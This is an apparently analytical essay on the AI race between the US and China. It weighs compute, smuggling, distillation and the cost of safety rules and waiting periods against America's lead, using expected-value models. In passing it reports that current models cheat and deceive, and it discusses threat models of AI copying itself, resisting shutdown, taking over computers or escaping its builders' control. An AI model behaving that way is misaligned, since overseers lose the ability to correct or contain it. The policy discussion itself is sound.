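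Finally, some people who say that China is ahead mean that it uses AI more widely, which is a separate question from which country has the best model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely AI is used, because a factory can download a free model without paying its developer.

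### The lead in compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That gives the United States roughly a sevenfold advantage. Astral Codex Ten's figure for 2025 was tenfold, which is fairly close given how much guesswork both estimates involve.

Chinese chip makers are unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy memory chips abroad.

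Smuggling has made a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of its compute. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The researchers made the estimate in two ways:

- They added up chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing from legitimate supply, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave about 530,000.
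- They multiplied the number of dealers inside China by how many chips each one seemed to sell. This gave about 700,000.

The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If the middle estimate is right, the American advantage would have been about 50% larger without smuggling.

These figures cover chips inside China, but Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100s, compared with about two million inside China. Adding the low figure to China's total would cut the American advantage from sevenfold to about fivefold. Adding the high figure would leave the two sides almost equal, but that figure is the most Chinese companies could have rented, and they may have rented less.

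### What testing and disclosure would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started his 1% estimate for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the cost of testing. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it would pay higher salaries. The next big model might cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would cost about a thousandth as much as the training.

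People who work at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested multiplying the cost of the tests by ten, which gives 1%. He guessed that audits and chip tracking would add another 1%, for a total of 2%.

If a model of a given size costs 2% more to train, the same budget buys a slightly smaller one. A tenfold advantage shrinks to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02).

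Alexander's exchange rate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage makes it possible to turn this result into days. If every tenfold takes the same time, T, the time lost is T × log₁₀(old advantage ÷ new advantage). With T at one to two years, the formula gives these results:

| Change | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 10 → 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
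| Rules that add 20% | 10 → 8.3 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Chip smuggling | 31 → 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Large legal chip sales to China | 10 → 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The formula probably overstates all of these losses. China has trailed by well under a year despite having far less compute, so a tenfold compute advantage may add only about six months to the US lead. In that case, the 2% rules would shorten the lead by less than two days and smuggling would shorten it by about three months, which leaves the comparison between rules and chips unchanged.

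Some safety rules could increase the lead. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. If tracking stopped most smuggling, its benefit would be many times its 1% cost. The benefit from better security is less certain, since companies already have billions of dollars at stake in protecting their weights.

### Chip sales and smuggling

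The chip figures in the table come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that forecast how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with large legal sales of advanced chips.

Alexander uses these numbers to question the motives of people who oppose safety rules because of China. Several of them, including David Sacks, have also supported selling more chips abroad. Supporters of chip sales argue that Chinese companies will put less effort into making their own chips if they can buy American ones. Alexander doubts this because Beijing has wanted to be self-sufficient in important technology for decades, and would probably buy American chips while still developing its own. His argument is persuasive against anyone who calls a 2%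 cost dangerous while supporting much larger chip exports, but not against someone who wants strict export controls and light safety rules.

American policy has since moved in both directions. In early 2026 the government loosened its export limits on chips just below the most advanced class. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders, and shipments to China can't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. IFP pointed out that the government gave no method for determining whether a sale takes chips away from American customers.

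In November, by contrast, the Commerce Department tightened its policy on renting chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Data centres in Asia have already started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

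A delay of six months per release would be at least twice as long as the waiting period Amodei has proposed for American companies. If Moonshot is right, one export rule could more than make up for the time the United States would lose to the waiting period. However, the forecast comes from unnamed people and describes the worst case for Moonshot. Companies have also found ways around earlier controls.

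### Krishnan's reply

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the 1 to 2% figure. He argues that no company can keep safety work so separate that it never slows anyone else down. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks they strain the business by much more than 2.5%.

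He thinks AI companies would face similar burdens. Engineers would have to check with more people before trying something, and brilliant young researchers might not want to work under more compliance requirements. Vague laws would leave companies unsure what they were allowed to do. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

Alexander's estimate already includes part of this, because he multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for staff, complexity and delay. Krishnan doesn't give a figure for how much the lawyers in his Facebook example slow the company down, and he accepts that Facebook presumably thinks they are worth it. On hiring, a reader with friends in AI research replied that most of them want careful development and that many had moved to Anthropic.

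But Krishnan is right that a loss of speed is worse than an extra expense. A one-off cost of 2% would set the United States back a few days in total. If rules slowed all American research by 2.5%, the country would lose about nine days every year. A 10% slowdown would lose it over a month every year, enough to use up a six-month lead in five years if China kept its pace. The important question is therefore how much rules would slow research, which neither writer measured.

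Neither of them measured what companies spend to comply with a safety law. The closest thing to a real figure is the 20% extra compute that OpenAI's new monitoring uses, though no law required the monitoring. If that 20% applied to all of OpenAI's training, the formula above would put the delay at one to two months, but it may apply to much less of the training.

Krishnan ends by listing five things that would change the answer, such as how quickly AI starts to improve itself and how soon China could catch up. Each has four possible settings, which makes 1,024 combinations. He is most worried about the ones where self-improvement is fast and the race is close, because a small delay could then decide who wins.

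Alexander's calculation also covers only the least strict rules, those requiring safety frameworks, incident reports, tests and audits. These were the rules legislators were seriously considering in 2025, and he accepted that much stricter ones might one day slow America down. The calculation doesn't cover a power to block models or a compulsory wait, both of which Amodei asked for a year later.

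### A wait of 60 to 90 days

AI is improving so quickly that two or three months is a long time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds at them half the time.

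The length of the tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.5 over 60 days and 1.8 over 90 days. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If a wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all progress, developers would still be at 27 hours when they could have reached 40 to 48.

If American models are six months ahead, then by the same formula they can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as Chinese models can. A complete stop of 60 days would cut that to 2.2 times, using up a third of the six months, and a stop of 90 days would cut it to 1.8 times, using up half. If the lead is only four months, a 90-day stop would use up three-quarters of it.

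Under Amodei's proposal, though, researchers could keep working with the old model during the wait, so they would lose only the new one's extra speed. If research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days sets it back by W × (1 − 1/g) days.

Suppose the new model makes research 50% faster, so that g is 1.5. During a 90-day wait, the researchers do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. The last column below shows how many such waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down.

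| Effect of the new model on research speed | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait | Waits until a six-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 12 days | 18 days | 10 to 15 |
| 50% faster | 20 days | 30 days | 6 to 9 |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days | 4 to 6 |
| Research stops completely during the wait | 60 days | 90 days | 2 to 3 |

A single wait would not come close to ending a six-month lead, but repeated waits could. If a new generation of models arrived every six months and each made research 50% faster, the lead would last three years or more. If each doubled research speed, the lead could be gone in two years.

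In Lifland's more detailed model, repeated waits delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months. The table shows a similar delay for two or three waits if each new model makes research 50% faster.

The wait slows research more as AI does more of the work, because each new model then adds more speed. It would also have a larger effect if new generations came faster. If a company finished a much better model every three months, a 90-day wait would always keep its researchers one generation behind. A fixed wait that seems reasonable in 2027 might therefore be too long a year later, at least for someone whose main concern is the lead.

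### If Chinese developers copy American models

These calculations assume that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, a delay in America also delays China, and the lead shrinks by less.

Distillation is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Distillation appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it as often as they like.

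Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of much larger operations. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the alleged total at no fewer than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

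It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from copying. An American official told Reuters that copying was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP, which is unsympathetic to Beijing, accepts that benchmark scores can't separate gains from copying from gains Chinese developers made themselves.

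Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, and the launch could slip into 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American defences against copying by distillation were part of the reason. The delay suggests that Zhipu depends on American models, although its trouble with compute may explain some of it.

If a share c of Chinese progress comes from copying, a delay of D days to American releases reduces the lead by roughly D × (1 − c) days. A 90-day delay would then reduce the lead by 90 days if there is no copying, or by 45 days if half of Chinese progress comes from copying. Gan's model is close to the second case, since its follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap while the leader pauses.

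This works only if a rule delays the release of new models, because Chinese developers need access to a model to copy it. Amodei's wait delays internal use but lets the company keep selling. A Chinese developer with a false account could then copy the new model on its first day, and even use it for research while the American company that built it had to wait. Banning sales during the wait would solve this but cost the company much more revenue. Better defences against distillation would be cheaper, and evidence from Zhipu suggests they are starting to work.

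### Delay at each rung

The estimates below combine the considerations above for a rule that binds every American developer and no Chinese developers. They cover delays to AI research unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Rung | Likely delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | A few days at most | Fairly high, unless Krishnan is right about lost speed |
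| 3. Required tests, with no wait for the results | A few days | Fairly high |
| 3. Required tests that must finish before release | About a month per release if officials get 30 days, as in Trump's voluntary scheme; much less for research | Medium |
| 4. Outside audits | A few days | Medium to low, because Alexander's 1% is a guess |
| 5. Power to block a model | Anything from none to an unlimited delay; Fable was off the market for 18 days in June | Very low |
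| 6. A 14-day wait | 3 to 7 days per generation | Low |
| 6. A 60-to-90-day wait | Two to six weeks per generation | Low |
| 7. A pause by the United States alone | Up to the full length of the pause, or about half if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying | High for the upper limit, low for the rest |

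## Does the danger of a Chinese lead justify slower safety work?

The danger of a Chinese lead is a good reason to reject rules that would use up most of America's lead, but a poor reason to reject the rules that states have already enacted, which probably shorten that lead by a few days at most. Whether it is a good reason to reject waiting periods and powers to block a model depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their AI, how long a lead lasts, and how bad it would be for America to come second. Most of the disagreement about the race is about those three questions, and the evidence on all of them is poor.

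### The argument for putting speed first

Politicians usually state only part of this argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collected many examples before criticising them. A full version needs five premises:

1. Whoever leads in AI gains lasting military and economic power. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country overtaken by China on AI would also lose ground in its economy, military, science and education.

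2. Chinese leadership would be much worse than American leadership. Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America pauses to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance in it.

3. Stricter rules would slow America down materially. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and gave looser regulation and cheaper energy as reasons. He soon softened this to say that China was just behind.

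4. China would not slow down in return. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive: "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." David Sacks's complaint that Biden hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same rests on this premise too.

5. The danger added by less safety work is smaller than the danger of losing. In an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

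If all five are true, safety work should give way whenever it costs much time.

### The version held by people who want regulation

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argues that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore wants any slowdown by democracies to be "limited by the lead" they hold.

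Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead, for example by spending extra months on alignment when AI began to improve itself quickly.

In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, distinguished commercial and military competition with China, which he wanted America to win, from the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and might need a treaty.

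Some hawks reject even Amodei's conditional slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Waller, in *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, wrote that America "can afford no peer competitor in AI". Amodei would give up some of the lead to allow time for safety work, but Waller seems to think no lead is large enough for that.

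### How much power would a lead bring?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. A better military AI gives an advantage only until the other side builds something as good. They say the only lasting victory would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and that policymakers who want that should say so openly.

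They have some historical support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not defeat the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb.

Hawks usually answer that AI could be different because it might give its owner a decisive military advantage. According to Transformer, the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance helped motivate Biden's export controls. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an advantage. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the weaker country could still threaten to destroy American cities.

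Experts disagree about the second condition. Some fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not on a network, so hackers would struggle to disable them.

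The sudden leap looks more plausible than it did a year ago. Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement is the strongest argument for expecting a lasting lead. In May 2026, they doubted it would be fast enough, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and chips and electricity would run short. Those limits are real, but AI has since sped up AI research at Anthropic and elsewhere.

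Faster progress can also make a lead of a given length worth more. At the pace METR measured, a country six months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's AI can. If that task length doubled every month, a six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. The follower would still reach the leader's present level in six months, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly. Task length is also a poor guide to who would win a war.

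Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. It might lead in hacking but not in robotics, or have the best model while its rival uses AI in more factories. Having a better chatbot also wouldn't give a country the minerals, factories, trained engineers and capable military it needs to build and use AI drones.

This objection works against vague claims about leadership, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, which need little besides software and computers. Bauschard's example of a serious gap is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect or repair the damage. Such an advantage might matter even if it lasted only a few months.

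The economic case for a lasting lead is weaker. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers can switch between models easily and that, unlike a social network, a model doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others use it. A leading company therefore finds it hard to lock out rivals. They admit there are good arguments on both sides, and investors who valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion evidently expect it to keep some advantage.

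### How bad would second place be?

Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) described a world led by China, in which the Chinese military would have bases across the globe, autocratic ideas would spread through international institutions, and the United States would lose its advanced industries and depend mostly on commodities, property and tourism. The forecast concerns Chinese power in general, and AI is only one of the technologies it covers.

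Anthropic argued more specifically in May 2026 that authoritarian governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders, and that AI could do much of that work instead. A government that no longer depended on people would be much harder to overthrow. This is probably the best reason to think that coming second to China could be permanently bad, at least for anyone under such a government's control.

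Critics dispute how far China would want to use such power abroad, and Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, questions whether it wants to dominate the world at all. One reply is that countries often become more aggressive once they are rich and strong. Another is that a country's past behaviour is little guide to what it would do if it could take over the world easily and with almost no risk. The second reply is persuasive, but it assumes that only China has superintelligence. A six-month Chinese lead in ordinary models is a much smaller danger.

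Others think Amodei compares the two countries unfairly. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Shultz also doubts that American companies are preventing it as carefully as Amodei says, because many of their models have misbehaved. The independent tests of Chinese models partly support Amodei on safeguards, but American companies' models have broken into real systems too.

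The comparison also depends on who would control a powerful American system. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers enormous power at home, probably more than elections, courts and Congress could restrain. A race would increase this danger because the government would have to build the system quickly and secretly. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei himself fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI to watch everyone.

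Hawks can reasonably prefer an American lead because the United States starts with elections, a free press and independent courts, while China would start with none of them. But the argument for speed depends on an American lead being much better than a Chinese one, and that difference shrinks if racing damages those institutions.

### Would the rules slow America but not China?

Requiring safety frameworks and incident reports would not slow America much. Long waiting periods plausibly would, and a long unilateral pause would. Some critics of the claim that rules slow innovation say that good rules speed it up.

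Abiri argues that clear rules encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Navigating AI Risks gives an older example. In the early 1970s, American credit card companies often made customers pay for fraud on stolen cards. A 1974 law limited what customers could owe, so the companies had to bear most of the losses. They responded by using neural networks to spot unusual purchases, one of the technology's first commercial uses. The law also made people trust credit cards more, and the industry grew.

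Hawks can reasonably reply that card fraud happens every day, so a company could see whether its new system was saving money, but nobody gets daily feedback on whether a test has prevented an AI from escaping. Rules about frequent, visible harms may well improve AI products, but rules about rare catastrophes will more often just add to companies' costs.

Whether China would slow down depends partly on whether it is racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI race rhetoric, examined the idea that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies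 that would benefit from lighter rules.

His view fits Beijing's emphasis on spreading cheap AI. According to the same paper, the two countries have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales.

There is also some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. In late 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards it, with more than $53 billion in investment. A secret government project would also leave few public traces. Even if China is not racing now, its officials will have a reason to start if American officials keep saying that the United States is racing to dominate the world. Arbel and Tokson consider this one of the worst effects of the race metaphor.

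Under Amodei's version of the argument, America can adopt any rule that delays it by less than its lead over China, even if China never slows down.

### Is less safety work the smaller danger?

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment concerns how the armed forces use AI, and it applies poorly to rules for companies. His memo orders the military to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He has since described barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

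An army can reasonably accept a tool that sometimes fails if the alternative is to fight without it. The failures mostly harm the people in that battle, and commanders can withdraw the tool afterwards. Neither is true of an AI system that copies itself and resists being shut down. Hegseth estimates neither risk, so his memo states the premise but isn't evidence for it.

The value of slowing down depends on what developers would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models cheat and deceive, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

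His two conditions are hard to satisfy together. He wants an extra year or two, but he also wants to slow down by no more than the American lead, which was about three to eight months in mid-2026. The United States could get a year only if China also slowed down, or if Chinese developers depended so heavily on copying that an American delay slowed them down too.

Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead for safety work also requires someone to decide to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumed both that the US government would care about safety when the time came and that China would not attack first. The Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be under control. After years of treating speed as the way to win, a country may not slow down at the critical point, when its lead would seem most valuable.

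The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, argues that a government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, but may be unable to undo the damage from releasing a system too early. Hawks would say that losing the lead might also be irreversible, so Rogoff's argument is strong only if leads are temporary.

### The critics' case that racing backfires

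Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal. To achieve it, he argues, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, free companies from rules that actually hold them back, and leave the country safer overall. He thinks it would do none of these.

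His evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is less impressive than it sounds, because easy tests hide differences that appear on hard ones. His account of security is better. He expects deregulation to do harm in three stages:

- In the near term, it removes checks on hacking and on propaganda that AI can produce in huge quantities.
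- Later, it removes the tests and the screening of DNA orders that help keep biological weapons out of the hands of small groups.
- In the long term, it encourages countries to deploy AGI that they can't control, because each wants to be first.

If every country reasons this way, each is exposed to the dangerous systems of all the others, which gives his article its title.

A hawk can rightly answer that rules on American models would not stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese one. But a company that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences can stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice. Such checks also don't slow AI development, so a hawk could accept them without giving up any of the five premises.

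#### A system powerful enough to win is powerful enough to escape

Katzke and Futerman argue that what supporters of a race believe makes racing irrational. A superintelligence that could defeat the army of any great power could also defeat the army of the country that built it, if that country lost control. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, and that developers would have the least time to notice a problem during such rapid improvement.

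Hawks can reply that American caution does not protect Americans from a Chinese accident, since a system that escaped in China would threaten everyone. This is a serious point, and it is why Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. But it is a reason to lead carefully, because if the United States raced without safeguards, it could have such an accident before China did.

Katzke and Futerman also think that a race could start a war. If Beijing believed that an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres before the project was finished. They consider three reasons China might not attack, and find none of them reassuring. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but supporters of a race assume that it does. The project might stay secret, but one of that size would be nearly impossible to hide. China might expect to win the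 race itself, but that expectation could be correct.

An attack could also happen outside the United States. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing could move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looked harmless would be a huge risk. But the paper also points out that Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in the balance of power.

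This critique applies mainly to a deliberate race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without joining such a race. A hawk who wants only better drones, stronger cyber defences and a growing AI industry can agree with nearly everything they say. But American companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so the hawk would still have to decide whether the government should let them.

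#### A copied breakthrough gives no lasting lead

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which used the same approach.

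Arbel and Tokson conclude that a faster leader also speeds up the follower. Rogoff argues that if China can copy or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race is a "recipe for disaster", because both sides take more risks and neither stays ahead.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which both depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. Hawks can argue that America should make AI harder to copy too, by limiting chip sales, guarding model weights and blocking distillation. That is a sensible argument for security and export controls, but it gives no reason to weaken safety tests.

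Where copying stays easy, a slowdown also costs less, so America gains little by racing and loses little by waiting.

### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements affect the answer. Suppose the United States must choose between full speed and a careful policy, and China races either way. The example uses these values:

- Losing control of AI costs 100.
- A permanent Chinese lead costs 60. One that lasts half as long costs 30, which is the starting value.
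- At full speed, the chance of losing control is 15%, and the chance that China ends up ahead is 20%.
- Under the careful policy, the chance of losing control falls to 10%, but the chance that China ends up ahead rises to 30%.

The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as the risk from a race to superintelligence. The other numbers are guesses, chosen to illustrate the trade-off. The paper bases its 15% on surveys with very different results. In one, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance, while typical estimates for human extinction alone are around 5%.

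A Chinese lead matters only if nobody loses control of AI first, so the expected harm is 15 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 30 = 20.1 at full speed and 10 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 30 = 18.1 under the careful policy. The careful policy is therefore slightly better. The table shows how the results change with different values.

| Values | Cost at full speed | Cost of caution | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20.1 | 18.1 | Caution |
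| Caution cuts the risk of losing control from 5% to 3% | 10.7 | 11.7 | Speed |
| A Chinese lead would be permanent | 25.2 | 26.2 | Speed |
| It would be permanent but cost only 40 | 21.8 | 20.8 | Caution |
| It would be permanent and cost 60, but caution raises its chance only to 21% | 25.2 | 21.3 | Caution |

With the starting probabilities, the better choice changes when the harm from coming second reaches 50, half the harm from losing control. A temporary Chinese lead could be that harmful only if a permanent one would be as bad as losing control. Some people may believe this. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. Someone who thinks losing control would mean human extinction, and counts the loss of all future generations, would rate the harm from coming second far below 50.

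The table follows a rough rule that compares two ratios. The first is the percentage points of risk a policy removes divided by the percentage points it adds to China's chance of leading. The second is the harm of finishing behind China divided by the harm of losing control. Caution is better if the first ratio is larger. At the starting values, the first is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 and the second is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3, so caution is better.

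Under this rule, a law that barely reduces the American lead can be worthwhile even to someone very worried about China, provided it makes losing control of AI less likely. If a law raised China's chance of leading by one percentage point, and a permanent Chinese lead were 60 percent as bad as losing control, the law would need to cut the risk of losing control by only about 0.6 points. A reporting requirement that never changed how a developer trained or released a model might not reduce that risk enough to be worthwhile.

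Amodei's fear of careless Chinese developers can also change the result. The starting values make losing control equally likely whichever country leads. If a Chinese lead instead carried its own risk of losing control, whatever America did, full speed would become the better choice once that risk rose above about 29%, with the other starting values unchanged. A hawk who doubts Chinese safety work therefore has a consistent argument for speed, even if American racing is dangerous too.

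#### When China responds

The example leaves out the possibility that China changes its plans. Roussel and colleagues let both countries choose between racing, with its 15% risk, and a pause that removes the risk. They measure how bad a disaster is in multiples of how good it would be to win. If second place is worth nothing and a small advantage usually decides the race, their formulas give these thresholds for pausing:

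| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Its follower | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Suppose both governments think a disaster would be four times as bad as winning would be good. If they are equally strong, each wants to pause only if the other does. If one is well ahead, the leader does better by pausing whether or not the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. If they instead think a disaster would be only three times as bad, the leader still pauses, but the follower races to overtake it.

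A comfortable lead makes restraint more attractive to the country that holds it. The leader pauses even though this cuts its chance of winning from 80% to 47% if the follower races, because its own racing creates most of the danger. Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing becomes easier to justify when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when neither side can be sure that superintelligence is possible.

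These thresholds are probably too favourable to a pause, because the model assumes a pause makes the winner's AI perfectly safe, while a real pause would remove only part of the risk. The model also ends the race as soon as one country succeeds, so it leaves out the danger that the loser carries on and builds an unsafe system.

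## Can the pressure be reduced without giving up the lead?

Congress could ease much of the pressure between American AI companies by setting the same limit on how fast they can all develop AI, and a modest limit would use up only part of the lead over China. The pressure between the two countries is harder to reduce. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither promised to slow down, and no system yet exists to verify such a promise.

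| Remedy | Race it addresses | What could defeat it | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Between companies | Evaluators cannot punish anyone | Begun at Anthropic, pilot at OpenAI |
| Agreement between rivals to slow down | Between companies | Antitrust law, or one company that refuses | Public statements and a lawsuit |
| Federal speed limit | Between American companies | A veto, or vague definitions | Proposal |
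| Tighter export controls | Between countries | Smuggling, Chinese hostility | Partly in force |
| Incident hotline | Between governments | A call that nobody answers | Agreed |
| Safety in parallel | Between countries | Either side losing interest | Under way, mostly voluntary |
| Verified mutual slowdown | Between countries | Hidden chips and hidden research | Idea |

### The employees' letter

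On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A day later, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By August 2 there were 1,324 signatures, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signers.

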